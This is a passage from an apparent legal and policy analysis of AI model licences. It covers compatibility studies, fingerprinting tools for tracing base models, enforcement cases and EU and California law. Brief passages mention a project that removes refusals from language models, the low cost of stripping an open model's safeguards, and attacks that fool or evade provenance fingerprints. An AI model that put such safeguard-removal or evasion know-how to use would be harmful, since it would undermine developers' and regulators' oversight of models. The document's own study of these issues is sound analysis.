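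They then traced each family of models from its oldest ancestor to its newest descendants and recorded the sequence of licences. A sequence such as "non-commercial, then Apache 2.0" counted as incompatible. Using only the stated labels, they found 250 distinct sequences, of which 87 (34.8%) were incompatible. Adding SemFin's predictions raised the figures to 154 of 419 (36.8%). The most common problem was a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use, which made up 40.4% of the problems found. Llama or Gemma terms followed by an ordinary licence made up 19.3%, and a RAIL licence followed by something else made up 5.3%.

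These percentages count each distinct sequence once, however many models share it. Families that keep Apache 2.0 or MIT throughout account for 60% of chains in the completed data but only two of the 419 sequences. The share of models with a conflict must therefore be much lower than a third. The method also misses some conflicts, because Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most downloaded parent of each merged model. A merger of a GPL model with a RAIL model would not appear as a conflict.

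If a developer uploaded a model without stating any terms, SemFin can estimate which licence she would probably have chosen, but she hasn't granted that licence to anyone. The predictions are useful for estimating how many conflicts the missing labels hide, but a company can't use them to determine whether it may use a particular model.

### From models to applications

The highest figures for lost restrictions are for applications that use the models. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of popular models with those of GitHub projects whose code loads them. They flagged 35.5% of the links between models and projects (128,568 of 362,424) as violations. In 85% of the flagged cases, the model had a licence written for AI, such as a RAIL or Llama licence, and the project had a permissive one.

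The result depends heavily on which licences are counted as compatible. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the rules from an earlier study to the same links, the rate fell to 1.1%, and under rules from the European Commission's licensing tool it was 3.2%. They consider their own figure more accurate because the older rules largely ignore the use restrictions in AI licences.

The 35.5% figure is too high as an estimate of breaches, although they are right that the older rules miss something. By their own reading, AI licences usually let an application's code have a different licence if the application includes the model's terms. Suppose Quill publishes the code of its writing app under the MIT licence, and the code downloads Finch from Northfield's page. The MIT licence covers Quill's code, and whoever runs it gets Finch from Northfield on Northfield's terms. Quill would have a problem if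 it bundled the weights with the app and presented everything as MIT, but comparing the two licence labels can't distinguish these cases.

Wang and colleagues reported an even higher rate, with conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains of applications, models and datasets. They counted a conflict whenever something had a more permissive licence than a component it used. This rule flags an MIT application that uses an Apache 2.0 model, although programmers routinely combine the two and Jewitt and colleagues put both licences in the same category. Such pairs made up 15% of the conflicts between applications and models. Another 23.5% involved an application with no licence that used an Apache 2.0 model. A missing licence creates uncertainty for people who want to reuse the application, but it doesn't show that anyone ignored the model's terms.

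### Tools that check compatibility

Several research groups have built programs to find these problems automatically. Their headline scores look similar but measure different things.

| Tool | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LiDetector | Reading the terms of AI licences correctly (F1) | 81% |
| LiAgent | Reading the terms of AI licences correctly (F1) | 84–89%, depending on the language model |
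| SemFin | Predicting a missing licence label | 74% |
| LicenseRec | Flagged application conflicts for which it could suggest a compatible licence | 86.4% |

Wang and colleagues built LiAgent, which uses a language model to read a licence and decide whether it permits, forbids or requires each of 23 actions, such as commercial use. If the answers contradict each other, a second step rereads the text and corrects them. They tested it on 124 software licences and 16 AI licences. The best version used DeepSeek-V3, which is far behind current models, so the same design would probably score higher with a newer one.

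Reading licences more accurately wouldn't fix a doubtful rule about which terms conflict. Wang and colleagues reported 60 of LiAgent's findings to the projects' developers. Eleven confirmed the problem, nine denied it and forty had not replied. Six of the confirmed cases involved AI licences, including MIT-licensed projects that used models under RAIL terms. The researchers had chosen popular, active projects and conflicts that a change of licence could fix, so the confirmation rate for all of LiAgent's findings could be lower.

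LicenseRec, which Jewitt and colleagues built for their 2025 study, suggests licences that would satisfy all of a project's components. It found a suitable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many of those conflicts were real. Changing the licence of an application built on a model also can't fix a problem further up the chain, such as the model's developer ignoring a non-commercial term in the training data's licence.

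Duan and colleagues' tool, MG Analyzer, instead relies on the user's description of what the project did with each component, such as fine-tuning a model or merging it with another. It identifies which terms each step triggers and distinguishes components that end up inside the finished model from those that only helped to make it. Openjourney, for instance, is a version of Stable Diffusion that its developer fine-tuned on images from Midjourney. It contains Stable Diffusion's weights but none of Midjourney's, yet the terms of both may matter.

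MG Analyzer also applies each licence's own definition of a derivative, so it treats online services differently under the Affero GPL and the ordinary GPL. This works better for model licences than comparing licence labels, because OpenRAIL-M and Meta's licence treat distillation differently. But the tool depends on an accurate description of how someone made the model. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face have named training data, according to the 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, and a developer who has concealed a base model is unlikely to enter it in a compliance tool.

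Standard licences designed for models would make checking easier. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set called the ModelGo Licenses. Developers choose which conditions to include, as they do with Creative Commons, and MG Analyzer already has rules for each option. New licences would do little for existing models unless their developers relicensed them.

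## Detecting breaches, enforcing terms and changing users' behaviour

A compatibility checker can't help against someone who conceals which model they used. To enforce its terms against such a person, a developer must notice the use, show that the model is its own, identify who is responsible and apply a sanction. In most known cases, someone other than the developer did much of this work.

### Noticing that someone is using the model

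A developer can count downloads from its official page but can't see what people do with the file afterwards. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which led the inquiry, notes that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

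The committees spent seven months on document requests and briefings to learn which AI models three companies were using. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid or signed an agreement with a Chinese developer, so no developer could have found them in its sales records.

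These uses may well be lawful, since Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models and Alibaba releases most of those under Apache 2.0. But a developer with stricter terms would have been just as unaware of such uses, and unlike a congressional committee, it can't demand documents.

### Identifying a hidden base model

Suppose Northfield suspects that Quill's writing app runs on Finch. The easiest clue to use is one Quill left by mistake, such as the name "Finch" in an error message or a web address. Another is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model processes. Model families often have their own lists of units, so a match suggests that the app runs on Finch. It doesn't prove it, because a developer can borrow a tokenizer and still train its own weights from scratch.

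Stronger evidence comes from fingerprints, measurable patterns that a model inherits from its parent. Fingerprints can survive fine-tuning because it usually changes the weights only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a model's weights and compares them with the weights at the same positions in 37 known base models. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. A compressed copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape.

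Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 published models whose parentage the makers had documented. It identified the right parent for all 13 that descended from one of eight candidates, and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong candidates. The test was small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the real proportions.

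A fingerprint also has to distinguish a model's derivatives from other models in the same series. A firm that fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, which is under Apache 2.0, shouldn't face a claim that it used the restricted Qwen3.8-Max. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measured the overall size of the weights in each layer of a model and compared how it varied from the first layer to the last. Across more than 110 pairs of models, those with a common base scored highest for similarity, those from the same series scored lower, and unrelated ones scored lowest. Older methods also recognised a common base, but often couldn't tell whether other pairs were from the same series or unrelated.

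If Quill keeps its weights private, Northfield can only ask the app questions. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) choose 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives, then check whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars trace a text's ancestry through variants passed from one copyist to another.

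In a test on 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older methods detected between 7% and 19% at the same false-alarm rate, partly because the test often compared answers to raw text with answers to chat-formatted prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used raw text throughout, the best older method detected 81.6%, against 89.8% for Stemma. This helps explain why *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced one of the older methods, reported detecting 80–90% of related models in its own tests.

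| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | The suspect's weights | 13 of 13 parents found, no false alarms in 107 comparisons |
| Refusal vectors | The suspect's weights | Right family for 76 of 76 models, from six candidates |
| *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* | Answers to questions | 80–90% found in its own test; 19% in Stemma's main test |
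| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to questions | 87.8% found, with 1% false alarms |
| Marked training data | Answers to questions, and a mark added in advance | 55% of distilled models found, with no false alarms |

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family by comparing refusal vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity linked to refusing requests. Its method chose the correct family in every test, but that family was always among the options, which a developer investigating an unknown model can't assume.

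When few suspects are guilty, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make wrong flags as common as correct ones. If Northfield tested 10,000 apps and 100 of them used Finch, Stemma would find about 88 of those and wrongly flag about 99 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on Stemma alone to attribute a model or enforce a licence. They also assume that the suspect isn't trying to evade the test. Their test questions come mainly from a public exam set, so Quill could train Finch-Raw to answer that set differently.

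Dishonest developers could manipulate some fingerprints as well, to claim somebody else's work. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on an older method, HuRef, whose results depend partly on the text fed to the models. By choosing that text carefully, the researchers raised the measured similarity between a Qwen model and an unrelated Llama model from 28% to 95%.

A 2025 dispute showed that a similarity score alone does little to settle whether one model was copied from another. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7 on that measure, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Huawei denied copying, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

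Distilled models are the hardest to trace because comparing weights can't reveal their origin. A developer can add a hidden statistical mark to the teacher model's answers in advance, and a student model trained on those answers may pick it up. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a technique that identified 55% of such students with no false alarms in the most realistic setting it tested, compared with 24% for an older technique. Marking suits hosted models better than open weights, since anyone who runs the teacher themselves can generate answers without the mark.

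### The licence generator and the case for tracking tools

Proof that Quill uses Finch doesn't show that anyone uses it to harass people. McDuff and three co-authors address this problem in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*. Their evidence comes partly from the RAIL Initiative's licence generator, which went online in March 2024. Every licence it produces contains ten bans, including one on weaponry and warfare, and users can add up to fifteen more.

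By May 2025 people had created 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. Over half covered models and nearly half covered source code, with some covering both. The most common type allowed research use only. About half of users customised the list of bans. The most popular optional ban was on intentionally deceiving others (25% of licences), followed by harassment (24%) and lawbreaking (23%). Bans on uses that risk death or injury were among the least popular, at 13–14%. The researchers suggest that people find it harder to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

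The paper presents the results as a sign that the community is converging on common terms. The data only weakly support this, because ten of the bans were mandatory and no more than a quarter of users chose any one optional ban. Creating a licence also doesn't mean that anyone released a model under it, although the paper lists several projects that did, including ones for maritime vision and autonomous driving.

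The researchers also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12.1% had terms restricting use, compared with 61.5% under open-source licences. These percentages probably refer to the licensed models. If so, the number with use restrictions had nearly doubled since January 2024, to about 79,000, while their share had halved. The two counts may be based on slightly different definitions of such licences.

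Adoption of the licences is fairly easy to track. The generator gives each licence a unique identifier, and Hugging Face lists licences as searchable labels. But the researchers describe tools for tracking whether people obey the terms as "severely lacking". The scanners companies use for open-source software can detect a licensed component, but not how somebody uses it. Many of the generator's users are academics or small organisations without the staff to investigate.

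The researchers propose combining fingerprints with a public forum for reporting violations and with watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output. A watermark might have let Dan's former wife trace his messages to Finch, unless Quill had switched it off. A forum would help most with harms that victims can see. Detecting private misuse would mean monitoring people on their own computers, which few developers could do and few users would accept. The researchers warn that without better tools, developers may deliberately weaken their models on risky subjects.

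### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The best-documented dispute over a model licence in 2026 concerned Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor launched on 19 March without mentioning an outside base model. Users soon spotted Kimi's name in a model identifier. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user asked the company to confirm or deny the connection and quoted a clause from the Kimi K2.5 licence. Like the later clause for K3, it requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, and it also covers products that use a derivative of the model.

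Cursor confirmed the connection within days. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president for developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. The clause sets no minimum share, so this makes no difference. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains that Cursor chose it after internal tests of coding knowledge and other skills.

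Moonshot didn't accuse Cursor of a breach. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated the company and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting provider, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

It is therefore unclear whether Cursor broke any terms. Its revenue was probably above the threshold, and naming Kimi in a technical report isn't the same as displaying the name in the product. But the partnership may have replaced the public licence. Moonshot's later licence for Kimi K3 avoids this uncertainty by exempting people who use the model through certified partners.

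Public embarrassment led Cursor to disclose its base model without a lawsuit or a fingerprint test. This worked because Cursor had a well-known product and customers who cared where the model came from. If a little-known company had sold the same software, people might never have asked which base model it used.

### Meta's takedown notices

Meta has tried to remove unauthorised copies. In early 2023 it offered its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, but the full weights appeared online within days. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice, claiming copyright or other exclusive rights in material that a repository was helping people download.

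Takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act work without a court ruling. A website that promptly removes material after a valid notice is protected from liability for its users' infringement, so it has a strong reason to comply even if the claim is doubtful. The uploader can object, and the site can then restore the material unless the claimant sues. GitHub applied Meta's notice to 403 repositories because Meta had alleged that all or most of the linked copies infringed its rights to the same extent as the original.

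Meta's takedown campaign didn't get the model back. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive that Llama was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Meta doesn't seem to have announced an end to the campaign, but in July it released Llama 2 to the public, which left it with much less reason to pursue copies of the older model.

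Meta has apparently used the same approach against a modified model. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, an undated repost from an online forum, describes a notice to Heretic, a project whose software removes refusals from language models. In response, the project withdrew all its versions of Llama. Meta's use policy forbids intentionally removing safeguards, so this may be a rare case of a developer enforcing a use restriction. However, the notice could also have relied on copyright or Llama's naming rules.

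### Intimate images and the missing lawsuits

Harmful uses of image generators have led to court action, but developers did not bring it. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly modify openly available image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Websites sell this as a service. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued Sol Ecom and other operators of such sites. The complaint, which Henderson and Lemley cite, describes how people had adapted open-source models to make such images.

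The city relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets public prosecutors seek injunctions and financial penalties for unlawful business practices. It didn't need to own any rights in the model, prove that the operators had agreed to a licence, or show that it had lost money. The model's developer would probably have needed to do at least one of these things, and suing would also have drawn attention to what its model could produce.

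When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction for breach of their AI terms. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit by a developer over a use restriction on open weights seems to have become public. Henderson and Lemley think developers hold back because the terms may be unenforceable. Suing also risks a ruling that weights have no copyright, which would weaken the developer's position against every other user. Sending a letter costs little and doesn't carry that risk, and a volunteer project may comply without challenging the claim.

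### What repositories and hosting providers can do

A repository such as Hugging Face can remove a model from the place where most people look for it. Its own terms let it decide what to store, so it doesn't need copyright in the weights. It can also close an uploader's account, or require people to log in and accept a licence before they download a model. A record of that acceptance gives the developer evidence of a contract.

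Repositories could also check where models come from. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and cite an earlier finding that over 60% of its models had no documented parent. Their tool takes about two minutes to examine a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a hundred computers could scan the whole site in about six weeks. If Mara uploaded Finch-Raw with an Apache 2.0 label, such a scan could link it to Finch, and Hugging Face could then ask her about the licence.

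Hosting providers know more about a model's users than its developer does. They usually have a customer's name and payment details, they know which model the customer runs, and they can cut off access immediately. A provider could also check whether a customer's revenue is above a licence threshold. To get any of this information about someone like Dan, a developer has to rely on the provider's cooperation or go to court, where it may have no claim against him.

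Repositories and hosting providers have little incentive to enforce another company's bans. They lose visitors or revenue when they remove popular models, and the takedown law protects them from copyright claims, not from complaints that a user broke a licence term against harassment. A hosting provider would also have to read customers' private writing to find many of the breaches. When these companies do act, they can remove too much. A single notice, for example, led GitHub to act against hundreds of repositories. There seem to be no public figures on how often repositories or hosts act because someone broke a use restriction.

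### Effects on different users

Large companies have lawyers who read licences, and a dispute could damage their reputations. Airbnb and DoorDash have no agreements with Chinese developers, which suggests that they chose models whose terms didn't require one. Politics may now influence such companies more than licences do. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the House report as a warning to American firms against using these models. Cursor's owner told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The licence dispute in March had only led Cursor to name its base model.

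Small firms are less visible and usually fall below the revenue thresholds, so many can ignore a licence without anyone noticing. But once a developer contacts them, they have little money to contest its claims. The Heretic project withdrew its Llama models although no US court had held that Meta owned any copyright in the weights.

Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictions also "chill good faith research". A researcher who tests whether a hosted model will help with a cyberattack may lose her account. She doesn't face that risk with open weights, but Meta's policy forbids removing safeguards, which she may need to do to measure how easily an attacker could. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* tells researchers whose plans are or might be prohibited to email a detailed request, which Meta considers case by case. A university that requires its researchers to get permission would therefore have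 to wait for Meta's approval before studying a weakness in Meta's model. Nobody seems to have measured how many projects researchers abandon or delay because of terms on open weights.

Licence terms probably affect anonymous criminals least. In September and October 2026 someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A person willing to risk prison for attacking a bank is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's most capable open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. There seems to be no study comparing how often people misuse similar models under restrictive and permissive licences. Such a study would be hard to do because most misuse leaves no sign of which model was involved.

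Foreign governments can also disregard the terms with little risk. Meta's ban on military use covers every army, but Meta has granted exceptions to US agencies and their partners, and on its help page it invites government agencies to request others. A hostile army can run Llama on its own computers without an exception and ignore the California courts. Henderson and Lemley note that OpenAI has caught foreign adversaries using its hosted systems for disinformation campaigns. Meta can't monitor downloaded copies of Llama in this way, so it may learn of a foreign military project only if the people involved publish their work.

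## Laws that rely on licence terms, and proposals for outside enforcers

San Francisco's city attorney could sue the operators of deepfake websites because a statute, not a licence, gave the office that power. Lawmakers can give a term in a model licence similar backing by requiring developers to include it and penalising people who ignore it. California has made one licence term compulsory. Lawmakers can also discourage restrictive terms, as the European Union does by offering developers an exemption that they lose if their licences are too restrictive.

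### California's compulsory licence term

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires a company that provides a system for generating images, video or audio to put a "latent disclosure" in the results. This is hidden data that names the provider, the system and its version, and records when the system made the content. The provider must also offer a free tool that detects the data. The disclosure duty doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't apply to Finch.

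A provider can add the hidden data on its own website, but someone else who runs the system could switch it off. Under the act, a provider that licenses its system must therefore require the licensee "by contract" to keep the system able to include the disclosure. Under the original act, a provider that learned a licensee had removed this ability had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

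Only the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. When the act took effect, the main duties and sanctions were as follows.

| Who | Duty | What a public authority can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Add the disclosure, require licensees to keep it, and revoke the licence if they remove it | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Licensee | Stop using the system once the provider has revoked the licence | A court order and legal costs |
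| Site that offers weights for download, from 2027 | Not knowingly offer a system that lacks the disclosures | $5,000 per violation |

The act was due to start in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment delayed it to 2 August, when the first requirements took effect (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). Another amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it applied immediately and rewrote the duties concerning licensees. It also removed a threshold that had limited the act to systems with more than a million monthly users.

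The deadline for revoking a licence changed while SB 1000 was going through the legislature. An early analysis by the California Legislature describes a version that cut it from 96 hours to 48. The June version set it at 72 hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). The 96-hour figure in older guides to the act may therefore be out of date.

The June version also made concessions to developers who don't know their users. A provider would have to act only against an "identifiable" licensee, and would have no duty to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees did with the system. The revised bill also referred to the terms of a licence rather than to a contract, which better fits a file that strangers download. The committee recorded no opposition to the bill.

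### What revocation does to a downloaded file

Suppose Northfield also publishes the weights of an image generator called Kestrel, along with software that adds the hidden data to each picture. Mara deletes that step and shares the result as Kestrel-Plain. A journalist notices and tells Northfield, which must now revoke Mara's licence. Northfield could close her account if she were using Kestrel through its website, but because she has the file, it can only send her a message, and Kestrel-Plain keeps working.

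The message still has more legal effect than it would without the act. In an ordinary dispute, Mara could reply that nobody owns copyright in the weights, so she doesn't need a licence. Here, her duty to stop comes from the act, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it without showing that Northfield owned the weights or lost money.

The act also gives Northfield a reason to enforce its own terms, which developers have otherwise rarely done. If it missed the deadline by 30 days, it could face a penalty of $150,000. However, its duty begins only when it knows about the change, so it may prefer not to look for changes.

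The statute may not reach beyond Mara, because the duty to stop applies to a "third-party licensee". If Quill downloaded Kestrel-Plain from Mara, it could argue that it never had a licence from Northfield, so there was nothing to revoke. Anyone with an unofficial copy might make the same argument. Northfield also can't notify people whose identities it doesn't know.

Other parts of the act may apply to these people without relying on a licence. The 2026 amendment extends the act to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. If modifying Kestrel counts as producing a system, Mara would have to include the disclosure herself. From January 2027, the 2025 amendment's rule for download sites would also prohibit Hugging Face from knowingly offering Kestrel-Plain, whether or not Northfield had revoked a licence.

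Permissive licences are hard to reconcile with the duty to revoke. The copyright grant in Apache 2.0 is "irrevocable" and lets people change any part of the work. A developer releasing an image generator under Apache 2.0 would have to add a term that protected the disclosure function and allowed revocation. The Open Source Initiative would probably not accept the result as an open-source licence.

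The disclosures may also not achieve much. Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who question whether anyone can reliably label AI-generated content. With open weights, separate software often adds the label after the model has made the picture, so a user may only need to delete a line of code to remove it. A law that keeps the label on copies from well-known companies and websites could still be useful, because many people never change the default settings.

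### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and give information about the model to businesses that build on it. They must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the documentation and information duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and certain details about the model.

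The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". Chae and colleagues explain that the act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of the most powerful models therefore have these duties whatever licence they use.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which licences qualify. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistributing the model, requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. These criteria suggest the following results for the licences of the models discussed earlier.

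| Term | Example | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Free for non-commercial use only | MiniMax M2.7 | Lost |
| Separate permission above 700 million users | Llama 4 | Lost |
| Separate agreement to sell access to the model | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max | Lost |
| Credit to the developer, or the same terms for modified versions | Copyleft licences | Kept |
| Ban on exploiting children | OpenRAIL-M | Probably kept |

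The Commission accepts licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. This makes it more lenient than the Open Source Initiative, which rejects all use restrictions. But some bans in RAIL licences would not meet this test. OpenRAIL-M's ban on disparaging others, for example, is probably too broad.

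Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 would be hard to classify, because it requires a security review for a stated safety purpose, but only of companies above a revenue threshold. The Commission could reasonably treat this requirement as a commercial restriction.

The exemption probably has little influence on developers like Moonshot. It saves them some paperwork, while a revenue clause might bring in a share of what the largest cloud companies earn from the model. The exemption matters more to a small developer that has no licensing income to lose and few staff to write documentation. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the act, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

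A developer that loses the exemption has to describe its restrictions to others. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's documentation form covers a model's intended use and the limits on it. Businesses that build on the model would then learn the terms from the developer, which could help with the lost notices and misleading labels common on Hugging Face.

### Excluding high-risk uses or the whole EU

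The AI Act imposes much stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. This classification depends partly on the purpose the provider intended, as shown by its instructions and advertising.

Suppose Northfield offers a general chat system based on Finch and clearly states that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system. A recruitment agency adapts it to rank job applicants anyway. Under Article 25 of the act, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Northfield would normally have to give the agency documentation and technical access, but its statement releases it from that duty.

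The act attaches a consequence to Northfield's statement of the exclusion, whether or not Northfield could enforce it as a contract, so the agency can't escape by showing that it never clicked "I agree". But the exclusion protects Northfield more than it protects job applicants. The agency must meet demanding rules for a system it didn't build, without the documents it would need to do so. An honest agency might not use the system, while a careless one might use it anyway and hope that no regulator noticed. Northfield couldn't rely on the exclusion if it advertised the system to recruiters.

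Under the Commission's guidelines, regional exclusions have a similar effect. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, including the use of its model in products sold there, a company that brings the model to the EU market in its own product becomes the model's provider. MiniMax's exclusion of the EU from its H3 licence could therefore shift legal duties to such a company. Meta's clause for Llama 4 is less likely to do so, because it lets people in the EU use products that others build with the model.

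### Official approval of licences

Henderson and Lemley quote a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, suggested that an agency could "require review and approval of model licenses" before a developer publishes the weights, or at later stages of a gradual release. The NTIA discussed this as an option, but its main recommendation was to monitor the risks of open weights and not restrict the weights for now.

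Officials could correct some of the faults in current licences, for example by rejecting a ban too vague for users to follow or requiring that a use policy form part of the licence. They would also answer to the public, unlike Meta's lawyers. But their approval wouldn't give a developer copyright in its weights or a contract with people who got the model from someone else. An approved licence would bind Quill no more than an unapproved one, unless a statute also made it unlawful to break the terms.

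An agency also couldn't review a licence for every modified model, because there would be too many. If it reviewed only the original developer's licence, it would depend on people like Mara to pass the terms on.

Approval would work better during a gradual release. A developer that first gives a model to fifty universities knows who they are and can have each one sign a contract. An official could check the contract before the developer widened access. This advantage disappears once anyone can download the weights.

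US officials have also supported private terms informally. Henderson and Lemley report that Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. If regulators adopted that view, a company's own rules could help determine what counts as unfair competition by its rivals. The dispute concerned a hosted service, but a weight licence that banned training rival models would raise the same issue.

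### An outside enforcer for copyleft licences

In 2023, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed that developers hand enforcement to a separate body, under a plan called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE). Schmit and Wagner describe it in the Undark article *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023).

Under the plan, developers would release models and datasets for free, on conditions that stay with the work when others build on it. The conditions could require a company to assess and disclose the risks of its product, label deepfakes, or report any bias it finds. Each developer would give its power to enforce the licence to a "quasi-governmental" body, which could fine offenders, publish guidance, issue warnings or recalls, and reward people who report breaches.

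Schmit and Wagner compare the body to a patent troll, a company that buys patents to sue people who infringe them. Their "troll for good" would be accountable to the community of AI developers. They argue that it could adapt its rules faster than a legislature could, and that companies outside the scheme would struggle because they couldn't use the models and data inside it. They leave open who would run the body and where it would be based.

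Most developers have no staff to investigate breaches, and many don't want to sue their own users. A specialised enforcer that acted for thousands of developers could pay for fingerprinting tools and experienced lawyers. It could also bring a test case without worrying about lost sales.

The plan's legal basis is weak. A patent troll owns the patents it enforces, but developers may own no rights in their weights that they could transfer. Even if copyright protects weights, US law doesn't let an owner transfer only the right to sue. In *Righthaven v. Hoehn* (2013), an appeals court rejected claims by a company that had acquired newspaper copyrights in order to sue people who copied articles, because the newspaper's owner had kept all the other rights. Developers would have to transfer real ownership to the enforcer, as the Free Software Foundation suggests for copyleft software. Even then,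 under *MDY v. Blizzard*, failing to report bias would probably not infringe copyright, because it has nothing to do with copying.

If weights have no protection, the enforcer could sue Mara for breach of contract but would have no claim against Quill. A licence also can't give anyone the power to impose fines, because US courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that require a payment meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it. A legislature could give the enforcer that power, but the scheme would then rely on the kind of law it was meant to do without.

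Schmit and Wagner's plan might work better for carefully assembled datasets, where the copyright claim is stronger, but the enforcer would still have to show that a dataset's terms cover the models trained on it.

If the body depended on fines and settlements, it would have more reason to pursue a rich company for a missing notice than a poor man for harassment. Public funding or membership fees would reduce this incentive. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost is the main obstacle to enforcement. Large developers can afford lawyers, some lawyers would take serious cases without charge, and courts can sometimes order the losing side to pay.

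The prediction that companies outside CAITE would struggle also looks weaker than it did in 2023. So many popular models now have permissive licences that these companies would still have plenty of good ones to build on.

### Safety cards, use policies and licences together

Chae and colleagues propose a scheme that relies less on lawsuits. A developer would publish a safety card describing the model, a use policy stating what people may not do with it, and a licence that makes the policy binding. The three documents would refer to one another, and the developer would check that they were consistent.

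The safety card is the most original part. It would list the other models that shaped the model, including any whose outputs the developer trained it on. It would also describe how the developer taught the model to refuse requests and how the model behaved in tests, such as when a user disguised a harmful request as fiction. Anyone who modified the model would have to test it again and update the card. Quill should therefore be able to learn from Finch-Raw's card that Mara had weakened the model's refusals.

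Current model pages often lack such details. Chae and colleagues found safety-related information for 75.2% of the 500 popular models they studied, but much of it was general warnings that a model might produce harmful content. More popular models didn't have more thorough documentation. The amount of information on a page depended mainly on who developed the model, which suggests that demand from users alone won't improve the pages.

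Chae and colleagues' revised version of Apache 2.0 lets a developer end the licence immediately after a material breach of the use policy, and requires the user to then stop using and sharing the model. But if no intellectual property right protects the weights, the user never needed a licence, so ending it does not by itself make further use unlawful, and the developer has to rely on contract.

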